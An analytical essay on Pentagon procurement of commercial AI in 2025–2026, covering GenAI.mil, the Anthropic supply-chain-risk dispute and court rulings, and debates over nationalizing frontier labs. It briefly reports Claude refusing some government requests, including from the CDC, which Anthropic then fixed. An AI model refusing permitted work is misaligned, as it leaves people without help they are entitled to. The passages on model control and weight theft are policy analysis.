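Use of GenAI.mil still grew quickly. More than a million people had used it within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The daily figure is hard to believe, because the CDAO said that just over 1.6 million people had used the portal at all in its first six months. In September, Stanley claimed up to 2 million users a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one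 week* (Graham, 2026) reports a similar number.

These figures show that military staff want AI tools, but not that they prefer commercial models to a government one, because the government had no frontier model of its own to put on the portal. Some users also have little choice of portal. A Navy spokesperson told Vincent that GenAI.mil is the mandated platform for everyone in the Department of the Navy. The Coast Guard is developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, although its staff reportedly have access to GenAI.mil too.

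Eight agreements for classified networks followed in May 2026. Some accounts give seven because the first announcement, on 1 May, did not include Oracle. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* covers that announcement, which named Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Michael added Oracle when he listed the partners at a later event in Washington, and the White House counted eight in June.

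The list is less of a change than its length suggests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its deal was the one it had announced in early March. Amazon and Microsoft had worked with the military on classified systems for years, and the AP could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. Nvidia and Reflection were new to such work.

### How much competition there has been

The eight suppliers do not sell interchangeable products. Oracle provides cloud computing, which is also much of what Amazon and Microsoft sell the military. Nvidia and Reflection offer open-weight models. An agency that needs a closed frontier model would mainly choose among Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. It could still switch between those three, but it would have much less bargaining power than with eight interchangeable suppliers.

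It is unclear how the department chose the first four companies, because neither Albon nor DefenseScoop names a losing bidder or the criteria for selection. DefenseScoop asked how the AI office had vetted the models beforehand, and the official replied that the department would assess their opportunities and risks during the prototype work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards did. If the department did not test the models first, it can hardly have picked the winners on measured performance. It may have meant the four to compete for orders afterwards. The original selection still matters, because a company that won a prototype agreement competitively can receive the production work without another competition.

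Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the xAI award in a September 2025 letter to Hegseth. She asked whether Elon Musk's company had benefited improperly from his access to defence data while he led the administration's cost-cutting drive. She also questioned whether Grok, the company's chatbot, was reliable enough. Shortly before the award, an update had led Grok to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Warren's complaints were about the choice of supplier and are compatible with wanting the Pentagon to buy AI commercially.

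The department has also limited competition since then. The January strategy called for an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, and the department shut out Anthropic, one of its original four suppliers, after the company insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies can therefore compete on quality, price and delivery, but have little room to offer different rules on use. However, one of the May agreements calls for human oversight of certain autonomous missions, according to a person familiar with it cited by the Associated Press.

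A personal interest may also have affected the treatment of Anthropic. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026) reports, from financial disclosures, that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor while he was helping to drive the decision to blacklist Anthropic. This does not prove that the stake influenced him, but it is a reason for caution about his account of an open contest. It is also a reason for caution about his "I hope not", since a private shareholder may have his own reasons for not wanting the government to buy in.

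GenAI.mil, the department's main AI portal, opened with only Google's Gemini and depended on that one supplier for almost nine months. The department announced its partnership with OpenAI after two months, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The portal still had only one supplier when Michael promised never to rely on a single model again. An official told Vincent that the department was building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock". The delay suggests that the department meant this but found it difficult, perhaps because each model needed security approval before it could handle sensitive material.

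An agency can also become dependent on the company that owns the software around the models, even when the models themselves compete. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, give the example of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence with AI. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. The project survived the loss of its main supplier, which could count in favour of buying. But Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that came out of the project, and the military pays to license it even though taxpayers funded its development. Commanders might be able to change the language model inside Maven fairly easily but still find it very hard to leave Palantir.

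Rand Waldron, who sells Oracle's cloud services to governments, told Nextgov/FCW that defence officials ask suppliers to make their systems work together because the best model today may not be the best in six months. "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers," he said. Oracle gains from such a policy because a cloud company can host models from all four.

### Whether officials are praising the only option they have

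Toh and Mullins trace the military's dependence on private technology to a shift that began by the end of the 1970s and sped up over the next two decades. The government outsourced technology development and shed much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall. If Toh and Mullins are right, today's officials inherited a department that could not build a frontier model, and their enthusiasm for the market is weak evidence of what they would do if it could.

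Suppliers have also limited what the agencies can buy. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their weights, because the government could then do much more than use the models. Anthropic told the same reporter that it does not share its weights. If at least one supplier would sell only access, the department's purchases are not evidence that it preferred access to weights.

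Defenders of the view can reply that Michael was in fact asked about an alternative. The government was already taking stakes in companies, and when the interviewer asked about doing so in AI, he said he hoped it would not. This is a good reply about equity, but the interviewer did not ask about a copy of the weights or a government laboratory, and Michael could oppose stakes in OpenAI and still want either.

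Defenders of this view can also draw on the history that Toh and Mullins tell. The government had more capacity of its own in the 1970s and chose to give much of it up, so its leaders preferred buying when they had more choice. Toh and Mullins believe those leaders were wrong about the results, but that would not change what they preferred. However, those leaders belonged to an earlier generation and were deciding about other technologies.

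A better test is which of the officials' reasons for buying would still apply if Congress gave the Pentagon the money, staff and legal authority to build its own models. Lack of talent would largely cease to be a reason, because the new staff would fill the gap. Speed would remain a reason only if a government laboratory could not keep up with the companies. Private capital would still matter somewhat, since any money saved on training a model could go to ships or pay. The wish to be able to switch suppliers would be least affected, because a single government laboratory would also be a sole supplier, and an agency unhappy with its model would have no alternative unless it also kept buying from companies. Michael says he needs redundancy, which would be a reason to buy even if the government could build its own models.

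The CDAO is replacing a working tool of its own with a commercial product, a small decision that also supports this view. It is retiring GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving the data into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. However, a search engine costs far less to replace than a frontier model and matters far less in a war.

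Toh and Mullins are content for the Pentagon to keep buying commercial technology, which they accept can save money and bring in private innovation. They also want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, particularly its data. Michael and Stanley could agree with much of that. They disagree with Toh and Mullins over whether a government that can replace its suppliers also needs to be able to do without them.

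Replacing a supplier works only while several companies have models of similar quality. Anthropic pulled ahead with Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that officials drafted plans to let some agencies use it during the government's dispute with the company, Washington Technology reports, and the NSA kept its access throughout. Those officials did not regard the eight approved companies as an adequate substitute for that work.

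## The view that agencies want control and care little about ownership

Some observers think the agencies would leave AI models and companies in private hands indefinitely, as long as they could decide how to use the models in military and intelligence work. Contracts would normally give them that power, and they would put pressure on any company that withheld it. Ownership would also give them control, but it would cost much more, and an agency with broad enough contract rights would have little reason to pay for it.

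The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in late 2025 and was still in the courts a year later, is the best available test of this view.

### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, set out a general version of this view in 2024. They predicted that more capable AI would cause more national security concerns, and that the government would respond by tightening its control over AI companies one measure at a time. They called this process soft nationalization and said explicitly that they were not recommending it.

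Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers. Some concern management, such as monitoring a company's daily work or joining it in a government project. Others would limit its research, its customers, its computing power or the uses of its models. Security levers include staff vetting, secrecy rules for research and protection against theft, while financial ones include special taxes and government purchases of shares. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to near-full control. Because the list includes share purchases, a government could own part of an AI company without coming close to what they call total nationalization.

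Cheng and Katzke thought total nationalization would be a last resort. American policymakers generally credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and have moved work from government to business since the 1980s. Several of the companies that own leading AI laboratories are worth more than $1 trillion each. The government could try to take only the laboratories, but they are closely tied to the rest of each company's business, and owners would resist in Congress and in court. Cheng and Katzke predicted that a combination of lesser measures would meet the government's security concerns in nearly every scenario.

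One reader objected that these legal and economic obstacles matter only if officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that a government very worried about superintelligence would find a way around them. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials would probably take several years to become that worried, and would try the lesser measures in the meantime. They also argued that the government wants control only over certain areas, such as cybersecurity, weapons development and China's access to the technology, so it was unclear what ownership would add.

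Most of their means of control would let the government restrict what a company does, whereas the Pentagon's main demand was that Anthropic lift its restrictions on the government.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

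At first, the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office awarded the company one of the four contracts of July 2025.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from early December to early March. After Hegseth's January strategy required an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts, an exception for Anthropic would have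 violated department policy.

Amodei's case was partly about reliability. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the two limits would contradict the values for which its founders had created it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

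The Pentagon's leaders believed that the law should limit military operations and that a private company should not add limits of its own. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. A company's refusal to allow these uses could still matter even if the Pentagon had no such plans, because commanders would have to work out whether a lawful operation might breach the company's definition of surveillance or autonomy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a critical supplier creates operational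 uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Michael gave two examples of this uncertainty. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that the existing contract clearly allowed. Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. A commander might still worry that a supplier that questioned one operation would refuse to support the next.

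More testing could have settled whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but not who should decide when it was. On surveillance, Anthropic wanted a contract to fill the gaps where the law is out of date, while the Pentagon's position left that to Congress and the courts.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department and its partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply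 Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The following afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

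Agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons programme, paused work that used Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department still wanted a deal. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

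The military also kept using Claude while it moved to other suppliers. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders, and direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities. The original 1950 act also included a power to requisition private property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. An order under the current act could have made Anthropic supply Claude, but it would not have given the government ownership of the model or the company.

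It is less clear that the act could have removed the two restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply, although Commerce can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale. The government could have replied that a company should not be able to get around the act by writing its objections into its standard terms. If the Pentagon had also wanted a version of Claude trained to refuse less, Anthropic could have argued that it did not make such a product. No court has decided these points for an AI model.

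Lin thought the threat undermined the government's later claims. By proposing to use the act, Hegseth treated Anthropic as essential to national security, but a few days later he was treating it as a danger to national security. He could hardly have believed both. The two threats are consistent, though, as ways of pressing Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, because either would have made those terms harder to refuse.

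### The two designations in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company take its challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic brought its challenge under the other, older law in Lin's court in San Francisco.

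On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Michael calling her decision "a disgrace" and claiming it contained dozens of factual errors. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. The two courts then reached opposite final decisions.

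| | Older law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Court's view of the motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to failed contract talks |

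Lin's decision depended partly on the technology. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the department or a contractor had installed a model, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users asked. It could change Claude only by training a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and argued that it could not trust the company to leave its models intact.

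Lin noted that Michael's memorandum repeatedly complained about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. She concluded that Trump and Hegseth had wanted to make a public example of the company, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, and that the older law gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

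The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, although it accepted that the company had no control over installed models. It reasoned that Anthropic could still influence how Claude behaved, because the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government requests, and held that the 2018 law did not require malicious intent. They found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out and criticises this reasoning. The law firm fears that such a broad reading could let the government treat a logistics company as a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. Defenders of the ruling can answer that the judges were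 deciding a wartime case about a technology that neither side could fully inspect.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will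 probably rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to early December 2026 showed no decision.

Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Contractors may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop using it if the department tells them to. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is much wider than the one in Lin's account, where only two restrictions remained in dispute.

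### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, subject to clauses on the two issues that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed on.

In a message to his staff, which The Information published in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards in this deal "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. He was criticising a rival that had just won business from his company. Anthropic had a written prohibition that it could neither monitor nor enforce, while OpenAI accepted a broader permission but kept technical means of detecting and blocking some uses.

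If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to let a supplier keep considerable practical control over a hosted model, which counts against the view that control was its main concern. The department might have cared more about who formally had the final say, or it might have accepted OpenAI's safeguards because it was about to lose Claude and needed a replacement.

Google was among the companies that made agreements for classified networks in May 2026. Hegseth's rule had been in place for almost four months by then, so Google presumably accepted an "any lawful use" term. One of the May agreements reportedly includes a clause on human oversight, which suggests that suppliers can still negotiate about particular uses. However, they seem unable to get an agreement that prohibits a use the law allows.

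A model can refuse an agency's requests even when the agency has permission to use it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the civilian public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### The June 2026 rules against disabling a system

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 extends the government's demands beyond permission to technical control. Agencies must ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary is able to block the use of an AI system on which military missions depend, or to disable or degrade it. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House fact sheet is slightly more permissive, because it describes prior approval as an exception to the whole rule, not just to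 the ban on modifications. On that reading, an agency could let a supplier switch off a faulty model.

The text refers to what a company can do, which a contract cannot always change. If a model runs on a company's servers, the company can promise not to switch it off but will still be able to. To comply strictly, an agency would have to run the model on servers that the supplier cannot reach. Claude Gov already met much of this standard, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down an installed copy. OpenAI's February agreement seems harder to reconcile with the rule, since OpenAI may update its safety software as it sees fit. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning supports a different conclusion, because if training a model and supplying updates counts as a way to manipulate it, every outside developer can manipulate its models.

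The memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as having internal behaviour that can be shaped towards chosen objectives. It does not specify whether the agency or the supplier should do the shaping, so an agency might comply without holding the weights.

When agency heads end a contract over a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, they may do so for default (the supplier failed to perform) or for convenience (no fault is required). The rule also covers subcontractors that supply AI. Waivers can cover, for example, urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence, and the agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

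It is unclear whether a refusal like Anthropic's would count as such a pattern. The memorandum's policy section contains no "any lawful use" requirement, and a company that rejects a term before signing has not broken a contract. But an agency could argue that a supplier insisting on usage limits is trying to keep the power to prevent use.

These rules do not require agencies to own the models. The specified penalty for a supplier that misbehaves is the loss of its contract, and internal development is allowed only as a fallback. The rules therefore suggest that the White House wants control and is content to leave ownership with companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* offers a different explanation, that the government shapes its relationship with AI companies because it is "unable to outbuild the frontier". On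 that account, the White House settled for contractual control and might still prefer to own the models.

### Whether the dispute shows a preference

Defenders of the view that agencies want control can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department spent about three months trying to change Anthropic's terms and threatened to compel supply. It punished the company and replaced it with others that accepted its conditions. It did not seize Claude, and no public record shows that it responded by asking for money to build its own model.

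The Pentagon's failure to take ownership of a model is weak evidence that it cares little about ownership, because ownership was hardly an option. The Defense Production Act would not have transferred ownership of Claude, and building a comparable model would have taken much longer than the six months Hegseth allowed for replacing it. Hegseth also had other suppliers to turn to in the meantime, as he told Amodei in February.

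The department's treatment of Anthropic before the ban is stronger evidence that it wanted control. Hegseth was prepared to lose a model he admired over two uses that his spokesman said the department did not want. Anthropic could not have enforced the restrictions technically in any case. An agency that cared only about performance would probably have accepted them, as the Pentagon had for the previous two years. Hegseth evidently cared a great deal about having the final say. But the department had earlier cleared and praised the same company under the same limits, which suggests that this was the preference of particular leaders from late 2025 onwards.

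How much the punishment adds to the evidence that agencies want control depends on which court was right about the motive. The designation shows how far the department would go to obtain control if it followed from failed contract talks, as the D.C. Circuit held, but it mostly shows anger if Lin was right that officials were retaliating against criticism. The breadth of Trump's order supports her reading, because it also covered civilian agencies that had no use for autonomous weapons. But the two motives can coexist, since punishing one company also warns the others. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

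Michael's email of 4 March is the best evidence that a contract would have satisfied the department. He had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, but he was still willing to sign if the wording was right. Lin thought the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. Michael's later opposition to government stakes and his reported threat of export controls suggest that he wants the companies to stay private and do as the government asks.

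Even so, his email is also consistent with a hidden wish to own, because an official who could not have a government model would also want the best available contract. Telling the two apart would require a case in which a supplier refused an important request and no other company could meet it. The case of Anthropic's Mythos model came close. Anthropic was already under a ban when agencies became interested in the model in April 2026, but officials did not try to take it. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, the budget office began preparing rules for using the model, and the National Security Agency started using it. But Anthropic was offering the model willingly and gave national security customers free help, so officials had no refusal to overcome.

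Even full contractual control over Claude would leave an agency dependent on Anthropic or a competitor for the next model. The Defense Production Act might force a company to fill an order for a product it already sells, but forcing unwilling researchers to invent a better one would be much harder. Ownership would not solve that problem either if the researchers could resign.

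## The view that national security will require government ownership

Some observers think the government will end up owning frontier AI even if its officials would rather contract for it. They expect AI to become powerful enough to decide wars. Foreign states would then do everything they could to steal the best models, and private companies could not stop them. The government also could not let a company's executives decide how the country used its most powerful weapon. It would therefore have to take over development of the most advanced models.

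These claims justify government ownership only if measures short of it would not be enough. A government worried about theft could vet a company's staff and guard its data centres, and one worried about a company's veto could write better contracts or compel supply. Many people who expect AI to be militarily decisive, and doubt that companies can protect it, still propose arrangements in which the companies keep ownership of their models.

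### What the main proposals say about ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in June 2024, in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would soon follow AGI and upset the military balance. He thought officials would do little for years and then act all at once, as they had when Covid arrived in 2020. The atomic bomb project also started slowly, with Einstein's letter reaching the president in 1939 and the full-scale effort beginning only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading laboratories, to convince the government to act.

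He recommended a government project as well as predicting one. Although he described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", he also called such a project the only sane option and wanted it to start early.

His project might involve government ownership, but he wrote that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon could resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He noted in a footnote that companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, and he called his own plan "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard. He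 therefore mainly foresaw very close contracting under government direction.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. By then, most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a government AI project. Some of his forecasts have deadlines in 2028 or later and could still come true.

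The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, sounds closer to ownership, but its specific measures are about contracts. It asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI-related items a "DX rating", which puts orders for them ahead of others. The commissioners did not ask for a government laboratory or a takeover.

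"Acquiring" AGI could mean buying it or owning it. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", though the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry. A year after the recommendation, the Commission put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

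*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, has a chapter called "Project ownership" about which department should be in charge. After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, the Harrises concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

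Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists the Harrises interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They thought the project would realistically have to be a public-private partnership, and they wanted private investors to keep earning returns from models the project could safely sell.

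Around the beginning of March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said at an investors' summit that Silicon Valley would bring about nationalization if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, Futurism reports. He was warning other companies and did not present nationalization as desirable. Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp had a commercial interest in urging the industry to cooperate.

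Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a government project was inevitable. SoylentNews, a discussion site, quotes Altman as also calling for a close partnership between governments and AI companies.

Vanderbilt University researchers Sitaraman and Pascal recommend public ownership. They want the government to build its own AI capacity alongside private companies, so it would not have to seize one of them.

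The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs". In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), he calls nationalization "a sovereignty question" and says the owners should receive nothing. He sees the Defense Production Act as the way to do this. But the act no longer includes a power to requisition property, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. His plan would therefore need more than an order under the current act.

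*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the act might support a single AGI project under direct government control, which would stop short of confiscation. It presents this as an extreme scenario for what the government might do, not as a forecast.

| Proponent | Prediction or recommendation | What the government would own |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Both | Possibly nothing; he mainly expected contracts or a joint venture |
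| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Recommendation | Not specified; the measures concern contracts |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Advice on how to run a project if the government starts one | Not specified; a public-private partnership |
| Karp | Conditional warning | The technology, if companies alienate the public and the military |
| Altman | Tentative support, but he thought it unlikely | An AGI project |
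| Sitaraman and Pascal | Recommendation | Some AI capacity of its own |
| Ackerman | Recommendation | The companies |

Whether nationalization is coming also depends on what the word means. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies but says nationalization has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and national security vetoes. He cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. By this definition nationalization is already under way, but this does not imply that the government will own a model or control a company.

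### Whether companies can stop foreign states from stealing models

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises rely most on the argument about theft. Aschenbrenner thought security alone was almost enough to require a government project, because a state that stole the weights would have the model itself, and a US lead would then be worth very little.

The Harrises use a scale of security levels that RAND researchers published in 2024. The highest, Security Level 5, is for systems that would attract "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", such as China's Ministry of State Security. Its requirements include a completely isolated network. The Harrises believe superintelligence would need this level of protection, and that the leading laboratories are far from providing it.

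The Harrises drew on more than 100 interviews over a year and on earlier conversations with employees of AI companies. Some of those employees said foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One described a running joke that his laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of the spying. The Harrises concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. They withheld their sources' names and blacked out parts of the text, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Their account also dates from April 2025, and they said then that most laboratories had already improved their security somewhat.

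The Harrises have a more easily checked reason for thinking companies need help. A spy can sometimes work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions, and the government's standards for preventing this are classified. They also say a project would need offensive counterintelligence, meaning operations against foreign spies before they strike. A private company cannot lawfully carry out many of these operations.

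Protecting a model's weights also requires protecting the data centre that holds them. A former special forces operator told the Harrises that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of a data centre, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A company in a race with China would then have to stop work or move its model somewhere less secure. But the Harrises estimated that preventing such attacks would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which any leading AI company could afford.

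Companies may therefore need the government's help against foreign states, but the government could help without owning them. It could share classified standards, vet staff and guard data centres, as it already does in various forms for defence contractors. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance while remaining private. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the danger but expected little punishment for poor security. If he was right, heavier penalties might improve security faster than a takeover.

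Ownership would not guarantee secrecy either. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and a government data centre built today would contain many of the same Chinese-made components as a private one. The Harrises warn that a national project would attract sabotage and even military attack.

### Whether a company could withhold the most powerful model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the problem of a supplier's veto in March 2026. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes his complaint that the department depended on a single company, which wanted to "insert their policy preferences" during an operation. In response, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, which was possible because several companies had models it could use.

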